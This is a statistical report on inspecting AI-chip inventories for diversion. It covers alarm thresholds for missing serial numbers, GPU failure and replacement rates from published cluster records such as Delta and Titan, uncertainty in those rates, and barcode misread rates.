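If the chips are independent and the expected number is right, a Poisson threshold above the mean cannot cause false alarms more often than intended, whatever the mix of good and bad boards.

Suppose, for example, that ten of the 100,000 boards have damaged labels and a 10 percent chance each of ending up unresolved, while the chance for each of the others stays at 0.00002. The expected number of unresolved boards rises from 2 to 3. The sum of the squared probabilities rises from 0.00004 to 0.10004, almost all of it from those ten boards, and Barbour and Hall's bound on the Poisson error becomes 0.032. The Poisson approximation gives a 1.19 percent chance of eight or more missing serials, and the true figure is 1.05 percent. The approximation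 is noticeably worse than before, but it errs on the safe side because it overstates this chance.

The guarantee depends on both conditions. If all the boards in one supplier's batch may share a fault, the chips are no longer independent, so the variance rises and the guarantee fails.

### A Gaussian alarm at three sigma

An inspector trained on nuclear balances might instead take the square root of the expected count as sigma and raise an alarm when the observed count exceeds the expected count by more than three sigma. The nominal false alarm probability would be 0.135 percent. The table compares this rule with the exact Poisson test.

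| Expected count | Gaussian rule: alarm at | True false alarm probability | Exact threshold for 0.135% | Its true false alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.44% | 5 | 0.017% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.11% |
| 30 | 47 | 0.25% | 49 | 0.089% |
| 3,000 | 3,165 | 0.144% | 3,167 | 0.128% |

At an expected count of 0.5, three sigma above the mean is 2.6, so three missing serials trigger the alarm. This happens in about one honest inspection in 70, but an inspector relying on the Gaussian approximation would expect one in 740. An agency that inspected 200 such sites a year would wrongly suspect about three a year instead of about one every four years.

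Burr and colleagues base the Gaussian on the many measurements in a nuclear balance. A count over 100,000 chips is also a sum of many terms, but nearly all of them are zero, so how close the total comes to a Gaussian depends on the expected number of errors. If that number is 0.5, the total is no closer to Gaussian at a site with a million chips than at one with a thousand.

The Gaussian approximation errs because the number of missing serials has a skewed distribution. The count cannot fall below zero but can occasionally rise far above the mean, so its upper tail is heavier than that of a symmetric curve. Slud (1977) proved in *Distribution Inequalities for the Binomial Law* that when $p$ is at most a quarter, the Gaussian approximation understates the chance of at least $k$ events for every $k$ at or above the mean.

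The usual correction for skewness raises the Gaussian limit by $(z^2-1)/6$ chips, where $z$ is the number of sigmas. At three sigma this is about 1.3 chips, whatever the expected count. Because counts are whole numbers, the limit rises by another half a chip. Together, these corrections explain why the exact threshold in every row of the table is one or two chips above the Gaussian one. This difference matters a great deal when the threshold is three, but hardly at all when it is 3,165.

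The true false-alarm probability at three sigma exceeds the nominal one by a fraction of roughly $4.4/\sqrt{\lambda}$, ignoring rounding. The excess is about 80 percent at an expected count of 30 and 14 percent at 1,000. It falls to 10 percent at an expected count of about 1,900, or about 140 at two sigma, where skewness matters less. The Gaussian is therefore adequate, at least in shape, for the yearly number of failures at a very large site, but poor for unexplained missing serials.

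In the lower tail the error is reversed. In Molenaar's calculations for 100 trials with $p = 0.1$, the Gaussian, even with a continuity correction, understates the chance of 18 or more events (1 percent) by 38 percent and overstates the chance of three or fewer (0.78 percent) by 93 percent. An inspector using it to look for suspiciously low counts would miss some of them. As $p$ rises, the Gaussian becomes more accurate than the Poisson. At $p = 0.3$, far above any plausible error rate for serial numbers, the chance of 42 or more events in 100 trials is 0.72 percent; the Gaussian estimate is 16 percent too low and the Poisson estimate about three times too high.

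Radiation laboratories, which have to decide whether a few extra counts mean that a sample is radioactive, have argued about the same approximation for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015) traces hypothesis tests for this purpose to at least 1962 and remarks that they still cause confusion and disagreement. Strom and Maclellan (2001), in *Evaluation of Eight Decision Rules for Low-Level Radioactivity Counting*, calculated the actual false positive rates of a traditional formula and found that they could be significantly higher than the chosen rate, because the formula does not properly allow for whole-number counts.

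Some researchers dispute that the approximations are at fault. Ramebäck, Persson and colleagues, in *A Monte Carlo method for calculation of the characteristic limits*, compared equations by the chemist Currie with simulations and found generally good agreement even at low counts. Currie (2008), in *On the Detection of Rare, and Moderately Rare Nuclear Events*, links the apparent excess of false positives to misuse of a common formula. The paper also examines the limits of the Gaussian approximation at 5 to 50 counts. For very rare events, it recommends exact methods that are more than half a century old, with nuclear treaty monitoring as one application. The current international standard for such measurements, ISO's *Capability of detection* (2025), still approximates Poisson counts by a Gaussian, though an annex covers the approximation's accuracy.

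The dispute applies only partly to chip counts. A laboratory usually compares a sample with a blank, so both counts are random, while an inspector with a known error rate has only one random count. A computer can calculate the exact sum for that inspector in a fraction of a second, so the inspector seems to have little reason to use anything else.

### Why the exact test runs below its nominal rate

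The exact test, shown in the last column of the table, can produce fewer false alarms than the inspector asked for, and it misses more thefts as a result. At an expected count of 0.5, its false alarm probability is 0.017 percent, about an eighth of the requested 0.135 percent.

This happens because the threshold must be a whole number. At an expected count of 0.5, thresholds of one, two, three, four and five missing serials give false alarm probabilities of 39, 9.0, 1.4, 0.18 and 0.017 percent. If an agreement sets a limit of 1 percent, the inspector has to use four missing serials and accept 0.18 percent, since three would exceed the limit. The gaps between available probabilities shrink as the expected count grows, and at 3,000 the threshold for a 1 percent limit gives 0.98 percent.

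One remedy is the mid-p value. The ordinary p-value is the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed. The mid-p value includes only half the probability of the observed count itself:

$$\text{mid-}p = P(X > k) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = k)$$

With an expected count of 0.5 and three missing serials, the ordinary p-value is 1.44 percent and the mid-p value is 0.81 percent, so a mid-p test at the 1 percent level raises an alarm at three. If someone had taken three chips, this test would be certain to raise an alarm, but the exact test, which has a threshold of four, would have only a 39 percent chance of doing so.

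The objection to the mid-p test is that its true false alarm probability in the same example is 1.44 percent, not the nominal 1 percent. Its defenders answer that its error rate is closer to the nominal one on average, over many sites with different expected counts. That may satisfy a researcher who runs many tests. But an operator accused under a treaty that caps this probability at 1 percent can fairly complain, because a good average across other sites does not reduce the probability of a false alarm at the operator's own.

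The other remedy achieves the nominal false alarm rate exactly by adding a random draw. The inspector always raises an alarm when four or more serials are missing, and raises one with 65 percent probability when exactly three are missing. The total false alarm probability is then 0.18 percent plus 65 percent of 1.26 percent, or 1 percent. The chance of detecting a theft of three chips is 79 percent.

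Randomised tests are mathematically valid, and statisticians use them in proofs. In practice, though, two sites with identical records could receive different verdicts because of a randomly generated number, and nobody could tell the operator of the flagged site what it did wrong. An inspector might also be tempted to draw the number again. Random verdicts are easier to defend if an alarm leads only to a closer inspection, since agencies already choose some inspections at random, but governments seem unlikely to accept a random draw as evidence of a violation.

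A simpler solution is to drop the round-number target for the false alarm probability. Once the parties agree on the expected count, they can choose from the short list of available probabilities. At a count of 0.5, they would have to decide whether 1.4 percent is tolerable or whether they want 0.18 percent. The agreement could then state the threshold and its true false alarm probability, and the test would not need a random draw.

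### Detecting a few diverted chips

If a thief takes $d$ chips and leaves no substitutes, the number of missing serials rises by $d$. The alarm sounds when the innocent errors supply the rest of the threshold, so

$$\text{detection probability} = P(X \ge c - d)$$

Because a definite number of chips has gone, it would be a mistake to use a Poisson with mean $\lambda + d$ instead, which would describe a random number of thefts with an average of $d$. The formula assumes that removing the chips does not change the innocent count, which is safe when $d$ is a small part of the site and $p$ is small.

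At the first example site, with an expected count of 2 and a threshold of seven, a thief who takes one chip has a 1.7 percent chance of triggering the alarm, compared with 0.45 percent for an honest operator. The chance rises to 5 percent for two chips, 32 percent for four, 59 percent for five and 86 percent for six. Seven missing chips reach the threshold by themselves, so the test always detects them.

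The next table gives the smallest theft the test detects with at least 90 percent probability when false alarms are limited to 1 percent. Under the Gaussian rule for nuclear material, a loss must be about 3.6 sigma to meet both targets.

| Expected count | Alarm threshold | Smallest theft detected with 90% probability | 3.6 sigma, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 5.1 |
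| 30 | 44 | 21 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 3,129 | about 200 | 197 |

The Gaussian estimate is too optimistic at the top of the table and about right at the bottom. For policy, this error matters less than how quickly the smallest theft inspectors can reliably detect grows with the expected count. If inspectors can reduce the number of unexplained discrepancies from 30 to 2 by checking records and re-reading labels, they can reliably detect a theft of 7 chips instead of 21. A statistical refinement such as the mid-p value lowers the detectable theft by at most one chip in these examples.

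A thief would therefore rather hide chips among reported failures than among missing serials. At the second example site, with 3,000 expected failures, falsely reporting 100 working chips as dead would have roughly a 30 percent chance of triggering the alarm. Taking the same 100 chips without any record would trigger the alarm at a site that expects two unexplained losses.

Adding up the counts from several visits makes it easier to detect someone who steals a few chips at a time. Suppose inspectors visit the first site every month, count only the new unresolved serials, and expect two from ordinary errors each time. If a thief takes two chips a month, the chance of detection is 5 percent on each visit and about 48 percent over a year. If the inspectors also add up the twelve counts, they expect 24 from ordinary errors, and the alarm threshold for a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent is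 37. With 24 stolen chips included, the chance of an alarm is over 99 percent. The yearly test also has a lower chance of a false alarm, 0.8 percent compared with 5 percent for the twelve monthly tests. But the thief has the first chips for a year before the yearly test is complete, so an inspector would probably want both tests.

### Setting a rate when no errors have turned up

All these thresholds depend on $p$, which has to be estimated. With good equipment and careful staff, a trial of label reading may well produce no errors. That result limits how high the error rate can be, but does not show that it is zero.

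If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Set this equal to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any rate above this limit would have produced at least one error in more than 95 percent of such trials. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30.

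In the IAEA manual's example, inspectors check 48 of 360 items and find none wrong. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/48, or 6.25 percent, which is 22.5 of the 360 items. The manual's limit is slightly lower, at 21, because the rule of three does not account for the inspectors having checked a good part of a finite stock.

By this rule, if inspectors read 1,000 labels without a mistake, the error rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 300 errors at a site with 100,000 chips. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than the 0.00002 in the first example, they would need about 150,000 readings without an error. The readings must also be independent. A thousand scans of clean labels from one batch, by one technician with one scanner, provide little evidence about the error rate for worn labels elsewhere.

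An inspector with only those 1,000 error-free readings has no good way to set a threshold. Suppose the true error rate is 0.002 percent and every error stays unresolved. If the inspector assumes the rate is zero, a single missing serial triggers the alarm, and 86 percent of inspections with no theft end in a false alarm. If the inspector instead uses the upper limit of 0.3 percent, the threshold for a 1 percent false alarm probability is 342 missing serials. A thief could then take 300 chips, and since ordinary errors add only two more on average, the total would typically be 40 below the threshold.

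## Field records of chip failure and the uncertainty in the failure rate

An inspector can start estimating the chip failure rate from records published by engineers at large computing clusters. Those engineers mostly want to know how often a computation stops and how long it takes to restart. An inventory changes only when a chip leaves the site for good, which happens far less often, so an inspector who uses a published rate without checking which events it counts could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

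### Interruptions, errors and removals

The word "failure" covers three different events in these records. In a job interruption, a computation stops. In a recoverable error, a chip malfunctions but works again after a restart or reset. In a permanent removal, someone takes the chip out for good, and this is the only one of the three events that takes a serial number off the physical list.

Thousands of GPUs work in step to train a large model, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. Engineers often restart the job, and *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often this works. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. A reset or a repair may fix some of the remaining failures, so not all of them lead to a chip being removed.

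Engineers also take servers out of use without finding a broken chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs where servers were excluded for poor performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed hardware failures. Modal, a company that rents GPUs from the big cloud providers, uses software that marks a whole server unhealthy when one GPU looks unhealthy, waits for the server's work to finish, and then reinstalls the server or disposes of it (Belotti and Chang, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, 2025). Disposing of a rented server presumably means handing it back, so Modal's log would show several GPUs gone even though none had left the cloud provider's building.

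A chip that fails permanently may stay in its rack. Huawei sorts faults in its AI chips into six levels, from benign ones that need no action to critical ones that require isolating the chip completely. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recovery software that carries on without the failed chip, which remains physically in the system. An inspector would still find the chip and be able to read its label.

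*DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017, had 58 incidents in a year. Only eight required replacing a device: five processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is a replacement rate of 0.8 percent a year, but with a single event the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.3 percent.

### The origin of the 6 and 9 percent rates

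Two annual failure rates for AI chips circulate online. The web page *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* gives 6.1 percent as its conservative estimate, and *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* gives about 9 percent. Both go back to the same run, in which Meta trained Llama 3. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), that run used 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in GPUs and the links between them accounted for 30 percent of the interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory for 17 percent.

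The run amounts to 2,424 GPU-years, meaning the equivalent of 2,424 GPUs working for one year. The first page divides 148 "faulty GPU" interruptions by that exposure to get 6.1 percent. Adding 17 percent of 419, or about 71 memory faults, gives 9.0 percent, which is probably how someone arrived at the second figure. (The sources don't quite agree, since 148 is 35 percent of 419 and not 30.)

Both rates are correct as interruption rates, but they are removal rates only if Meta threw out a GPU every time one stopped the job, and the interruption counts are not evidence that it did. The first page also gives a central estimate of 4 percent, assuming that about half of the GPU interruptions required a replacement. It supports this with figures on spare capacity and repair times, not a count of replaced GPUs.

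Other alarming figures have the same problem. *From Detection to Recovery* repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is about 17.5 failures per 100 GPU-years, close to the 17.3 unexpected interruptions per 100 GPU-years in the Llama 3 run. Li and colleagues repeat a claim that 2 to 5 percent of servers have a hardware failure each month. An inspector who mistook this for a scrapping rate would expect an operator to lose between a fifth and almost half of its servers every year.

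*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a more recent job, with about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which at eight GPUs to a server is about 10 per 100 GPU-years. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. GPU memory caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50, but these counts do not show how many of the GPUs were returned to use.

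Hoffman and Smith (2026), who are NVIDIA engineers, remark in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 percent guarantees a failure every day. If every such failure led to a GPU's removal, the annual removal rate would be 3.65 percent, but the talk's abstract does not say how many GPUs were replaced.

Companies make warranty payments for hardware that customers have found defective. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's claims rose from $81 million in 2024 to $894 million in 2025. As a share of sales, they rose from 0.17 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the last. These sums can't be converted into a number of failed chips, because they cover all of the company's products and depend on the cost of a repair, which tariffs and a memory shortage have raised. Still,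 the increase suggests that an inspector should be slow to assume that last year's failure rate still holds.

### Replacements on Delta

The best recent count of replacements comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 448 A100 GPUs for 895 days and 608 newer H100s for 146 days. In those periods, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821. Staff replaced four A100s, which would no longer start up, and two H100s with memory faults.

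The gap is so wide partly because many of the errors have little to do with worn-out chips. More than half of the A100 errors came from the unit that manages memory addresses, and a bug in a user's program can trigger such errors. A GPU can also replace a bad row of memory with a spare at the next reset, or shut down only the affected program. The H100s contained or repaired 92 percent of uncorrectable memory errors in these ways. In one incident, recovery took 19 hours, during which the server was unavailable but its inventory did not change.

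The table puts the records on the same scale. The rates follow from dividing each published count by the number of GPU-years.

| Record | Event | Events per 100 GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, H100 | Unexpected interruption | 17 |
| Llama 3 run, H100 | Interruption due to a GPU or its memory | 9.0 |
| Job on 32,000 GPUs | Interruption | about 10 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, V100 | Incident | 45 |
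| *DumpsterCluster*, V100 | GPU replaced | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100 | Critical error | 1,350 |
| Delta, A100 | GPU replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100 | Critical error | 750 |
| Delta, H100 | GPU replaced | 0.82 |

Together, Delta's two groups lost six GPUs in 1,342 GPU-years, or 0.45 percent a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same rate, probably from Delta. A site with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year at that rate, compared with 9,000 at the 9 percent rate. If an operator diverted 8,000 chips in a year and reported them as broken, the losses would look normal to an inspector who believed the 9 percent rate.

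Six removals are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If removals follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.93 percent a year for the A100s and 0.10 to 3.0 percent for the H100s, so we can't tell from these records whether H100s break more often. Delta's GPUs were also in use only 41 to 51 percent of the time on average, and its H100s had been in service for less than half a year. A company that trains models around the clock for five years may well see a higher rate.

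### Titan, one serial number at a time

A much larger record exists for Titan, an older machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs in service at any one time. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation and published the data. The data have one line per GPU, listing its serial number, position, batch, length of service and type of failure. An inspectorate would want similar records from every operator.

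*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan had one GPU failure every seven days for about its first two years, an annual rate of 0.28 percent. Its operators had projected one a day, or 2 percent a year. GPU failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the worst point Titan was losing 12 servers a day, each with one GPU, which is an annual rate of 23 percent. The investigators eventually found a manufacturing defect in a resistor on the card that carries the GPU. Silver sulfide formed on the resistor over the years, and heat made it fail sooner.

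Suppose an inspector had used Titan's failure history to set an alarm in early 2015. The expected number of failures would have been 52 a year, and the fixed-rate Poisson test would have put the threshold for a 1 percent false alarm probability at about 70. At the peak, Titan had more than that many failures in six days, although nobody had diverted any chips. The estimated rate had been accurate for the years it came from.

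*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses records of the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 dropped off the bus, meaning that the server's main processor lost contact with them, and 3,093 had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the GPU can detect but not correct. The other 15,099 had not failed when their record ended. Both kinds of failure often led to a replacement, but the number of failures is not the number of removals, because the laboratory also replaced GPUs that had not failed. By July 2017 it had replaced 9,500 GPUs, many of them because a model from NVIDIA predicted that they would soon fail.

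Min and colleagues left out the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards. Few of these had failed, and they seemed to fail for different reasons, so pooling them with the older GPUs would have been misleading. Zimmer and colleagues reported that, after the replacements, the 9,500 new GPUs had about one failure a day and the 9,188 old ones had about five.

Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, so the GPUs at the top ran hotter and failed sooner. Failure rates also differed among the 200 cabinets. Min and colleagues found that this pattern followed the order in which network cables connected the cabinets more clearly than the cabinets' order on the floor. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, attribute this to the scheduling software, which tends to give each job a block of GPUs that are neighbours on the network,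 so those GPUs work hard at the same times. Their model therefore has one random effect for a cabinet's place in the room, which affects how heat escapes, and another for its place in the network, which affects how much heat the jobs produce.

Two other reanalyses use the same data. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*, show that adjacent cabinets tend to have similar failure rates, and test a faster way to fit models with this kind of correlation. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, predict each type of failure with a neural network that separately processes the cabinet's location and the GPU's position inside it. Statisticians have become steadily better at explaining which of Titan's GPUs failed and when. But an inspector needs to know how far total failures at another site might differ from the forecast,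 and Titan provides only one example for estimating that.

### Why shared causes matter so much

The fixed-rate tests assume that chips fail independently. A faulty resistor breaks that assumption, because if one board from a batch has it, the others probably do too. Failures are also linked among chips that share a cooling fault or a demanding job.

This is consistent with the earlier result that differences between chips make the total slightly more predictable, because that result applies only when the inspector knows the average rate. At Titan in early 2015, nobody knew that the average was about to rise, and it rose for thousands of GPUs at once.

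To see how much this adds to the variance, let $P$ be the failure rate that all $N$ chips at a site share in a given year. The inspector doesn't know $P$, but expects it to be about $p$, with a standard deviation of $\tau$. For any particular value of $P$ the chips fail independently, so the number of failures $X$ is binomial with mean $NP$ and variance $NP(1-P)$. The total variance is the average of the binomial variance plus the variance of the binomial mean:

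$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[NP(1-P)] + \mathrm{Var}(NP)$$

Because $E[P^2] = p^2 + \tau^2$, the first term equals $N(p - p^2 - \tau^2)$. The second equals $N^2\tau^2$. Adding them gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\tau^2$$

This formula holds whatever the distribution of $P$. Statisticians usually choose the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $p = a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $p(1-p)/(a+b+1)$. The count then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with variance

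$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho], \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two chips. When it is zero, the variance is the ordinary binomial one.

### An uncertain rate at 100,000 chips

The earlier example assumes a site with 100,000 chips and an annual failure rate of 3 percent. This illustrative rate is above Delta's replacement rate and below the rates from the Llama 3 run. The blogger Goedecke relays a comment that an academic cluster had a failure rate below 20 percent over six years, which is consistent with up to 3.7 percent a year. At 3 percent, the expected number of failures is 3,000 a year, with a standard deviation of 54 if the rate is exactly right.

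If the failure rate is uncertain by half a percentage point ($\tau = 0.005$), the second term in the variance is about 250,000, and the standard deviation of the count rises from 54 to 503.

With these figures, the correlation $\rho$ behind this is only 0.00086, so learning that one chip has failed should raise the estimated chance of failure for any other chip from 3 percent to just 3.08 percent. An engineer comparing chips two at a time would not notice the difference. But the site has five billion pairs of chips, and every pair contributes to the variance.

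The two sources of variance are equal when $N - 1 = p(1-p)/\tau^2$, which happens at 1,165 chips. Above that number, uncertainty about the failure rate contributes more of the variance.

| Chips | Expected losses | Standard deviation, known rate | Standard deviation, rate uncertain by 0.5 points | Uncertain-rate figure as a share of expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 25% |
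| 10,000 | 300 | 17 | 53 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 54 | 503 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 171 | 5,003 | 17% |

Like the systematic errors in a nuclear balance, uncertainty about a shared failure rate does not average out. The last column of the table falls as chips are added but levels off at 17 percent, because $\tau/p$ is one sixth. A big site would be relatively easier to check than a small one if the binomial rate were known, but uncertainty about the rate removes most of that advantage.

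The fixed-rate test set a threshold of 3,129 failures for a false alarm probability of 1 percent. If the failure rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, honest sites will exceed that threshold about 38 percent of the time. A beta-binomial test with a true false alarm probability of 1 percent needs a threshold of about 4,290. If a thief can report stolen chips as broken, the smallest diversion that the test detects with 90 percent probability then rises from 200 chips a year to about 1,900.

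An uncertainty of half a percentage point in the failure rate is not a pessimistic guess. To estimate a 3 percent rate with that uncertainty, an inspector would need a clean record of about 1,160 GPU-years from chips of exactly the same kind. Delta's whole record is only slightly larger, and Titan's failure rate changed by more than 20 percentage points within a few years.

Only part of this uncertainty shrinks with time. If the failure rate is constant but poorly known, each year's verified removals narrow the estimate. If the rate changes from year to year, because of a hot summer or a new workload, the inspector can learn from a long history only how large the changes usually are. The formula gives the same variance for next year's count in both cases, but the cases differ over several years, because underestimating a constant rate produces an excess every year that does not average out.

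### The negative binomial, and where rate uncertainty hardly matters

An inspector may know the expected number of failures without knowing how many chips were at risk. The natural model is then a Poisson distribution whose mean is itself uncertain. If the mean follows a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values, the count follows a negative binomial distribution with

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{k}$$

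where $\lambda$ is the expected count and $k$ measures how well the inspector knows it. A large $k$ brings the distribution back to the Poisson. An uncertainty of one sixth in the mean corresponds to $k = 36$. For 3,000 expected failures the standard deviation is again 503, so at this scale the negative binomial and the beta-binomial are interchangeable.

The two terms in the formula are equal when $\lambda = k$, here at 36 expected events, so uncertainty in the rate matters less when the expected count is well below that. At the earlier site with two expected unexplained missing serials, an uncertainty of one sixth in that average raises the false alarm probability only from 0.45 to 0.59 percent. A rough estimate of the error rate is therefore enough for the missing serials test, provided that the expected count is small and the errors do not come in batches, but the test for excess failures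 at a large site requires a more precise estimate of the failure rate.

Neither the beta nor the gamma model handles a jump like Titan's well. With the values used here, both have a single hump and give almost no probability to a year with several times the usual failures. Suppose a site normally loses 3,000 chips a year but has a 2 percent chance each year of a hidden defect that destroys another 20,000. Keeping the false alarm probability under 2 percent would then require a threshold of at least about 20,000, which would miss almost any theft. It makes more sense to set the threshold for ordinary years and treat a claimed defect separately. A defect such as a bad resistor leaves evidence, since the failed boards should share a production batch, other customers should see the same fault, and the manufacturer should be able to find it under a microscope.

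Correlation within batches also matters when the chips come from several suppliers. If the 100,000 chips consist of ten batches of 10,000, and each batch has its own independent failure rate with an uncertainty of half a percentage point, the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 167, about a third of what it would be with a single shared rate. This reduction depends on the batches being independent, and ten batches of the same board in the same hot building probably aren't.

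### Comparing a site with a reference fleet

An inspector can try to cancel the failure rate out of the calculation by comparing the site's chips with other chips that should fail at the same rate. Systematic errors can cancel out of a nuclear material balance in a similar way.

Let the site have an exposure of $E_1$ chip-years and report $X$ failures, while the reference fleet has $E_2$ chip-years and $Y$ failures. If both counts are Poisson with the same unknown rate $r$, their means are $rE_1$ and $rE_2$, and the total has mean $r(E_1 + E_2)$. Dividing the probability of a particular pair of counts by the probability of their total, $n$, cancels every $r$ and leaves a binomial:

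$$P(X = x \mid X + Y = n) = \binom{n}{x}\pi^x(1-\pi)^{n-x}, \qquad \pi = \frac{E_1}{E_1 + E_2}$$

In effect, the inspector pools the failures from both fleets and checks whether the site has more than expected for the size of its fleet. If the two fleets are the same size, each failure should be equally likely to come from either one.

Suppose a reference fleet of 100,000 chips had 3,000 failures in the same year. For a site that also has 100,000 chips, a test with a false alarm probability of at most 1 percent would trigger an alarm at 3,184 failures. The smallest diversion it would detect with 90 percent probability is about 280 chips. That is larger than the 200 for a rate known exactly, because the reference count also varies by chance, but far smaller than 1,900.

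A small reference fleet makes the test much less sensitive. With Delta's six replacements in 1,342 GPU-years as the reference, the expected number of removals at a site with 100,000 chips would be about 450 a year, but the alarm would not sound until the site reported about 1,090.

The comparison works only if the two fleets have the same failure rate, and Titan shows that even closely matched fleets can differ. Its 9,500 new GPUs and 9,188 old ones had the same design, stood in the same room and served the same users, but the new group had one failure a day and the old group had five. Over a month, that is about 30 failures and 150. If an inspector had used the new GPUs as the reference, the old GPUs' expected share of those 180 failures would have been 88.5, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The actual count was more than nine standard deviations higher, so the inspector would have accused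 Oak Ridge of diversion when a resistor had caused the extra failures.

Differences in operation can make the comparison unreliable even when the chips are identical. Belotti and Chang report that one cloud provider ran its H100s too hot for several months in 2025, with some reaching 94°C, and that another provider's A10 GPUs had more uncorrectable memory errors in one region than elsewhere. The comparison removes only the uncertainty that the two fleets share, so if each fleet's failure rate varies independently by half a percentage point around 3 percent, the test against an equal-sized fleet raises a false alarm about 40 percent of the time.

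A suitable reference fleet would need chips of the same model, production batch and age, with similar temperatures and workloads. Both operators would also have to apply the same rule for replacing chips, since one that replaces boards after a single memory error will report more removals than one that waits for the third. Someone would have to check the reference fleet's removals independently, because if one company ran both fleets and overstated the failures in each by the same proportion, the test would not detect it. Several reference fleets would be better than one, because the inspector could estimate $\tau$ from the spread among them.

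### Chips that leave because they no longer pay

Some chips still work when they leave a data centre. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explains why an owner might remove them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so in a building with a fixed power supply, replacing old chips lets the owner do more computing with the same electricity. The rental price of an H100 also fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. Once a chip earns less than its electricity and cooling cost, its owner has good reason to switch it off, even if it has never had a fault.

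Operators decide when to retire old chips, and no failure distribution describes that decision. An operator may keep every old chip for years and then remove 20,000 in a week because new ones have arrived. Tax rules and power contracts may affect the date more than the condition of the chips does. Titan's preventive replacements were also decisions, although a defect prompted them.

An inspector should therefore leave retirements out of the failure count and reduce the chip-years of exposure to account for them. If a site with 100,000 chips retires 20,000 halfway through the year, it has 90,000 chip-years of exposure, and the expected number of failures at a 3 percent annual rate is 2,700 instead of 3,000. If the inspector counted the retirements as failures, the total would be about 22,700, and the test would raise an alarm over retirements the operator had announced.

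Separating retired chips from failed ones lets a thief avoid the failure test by labeling stolen chips as retired. Retired chips are also more valuable to steal than broken ones because they still work. An operator may truthfully call a chip too expensive to run in its building, yet the chip can still be valuable to a buyer who has cheap power or cannot legally obtain anything newer. For retired chips, the inspector therefore has to verify where each serial number went, for example with a destruction certificate or a matching entry at the site that received it.

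## Experiments on how often identifiers are misread

Tracking a retired chip from one site to another requires reading its serial number correctly at both. Reading can go wrong in three ways: a no-read, where the inspector gets no serial from a chip that is present; a misread, where the inspector gets a wrong serial; and a duplicate read, where one chip produces two readings. The misread rate matters more than the no-read rate because nobody notices a misread at the time. An inspector notices a no-read and tries again, so a scanner that fails on one label in ten but never returns a wrong number is slow but fairly harmless.

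### Barcodes in the laboratory

A linear barcode stores characters in a row of bars, and a two-dimensional code stores them in a grid or in stacked rows. Researchers at Ohio University measured misreads of both in two undated robotic tests. In one, the *Code 16K and Code 49 Data Integrity Test*, a robot moved 1,000 labels of each type under four laser scanners. The labels were on surfaces shaped like wristbands, pill bottles, flat packages and test tubes. The scanners read about 69 million characters with 23 errors. Of these, 21 were in UPC-A, the barcode on American groceries, and one was in Code 128, a common linear code for letters and digits.

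Ohio University's *Datamatrix and PDF417 Data Integrity Test* covered more than 94 million characters, with 1,080 labels of each type and 288 readings of each label. The two-dimensional codes, Data Matrix and PDF417, had no errors, and the older linear Code 39 had eleven. The researchers put the 95 percent upper limit on Data Matrix's error rate at one in 10.5 million characters, matching the rule of three for 31 million error-free characters.

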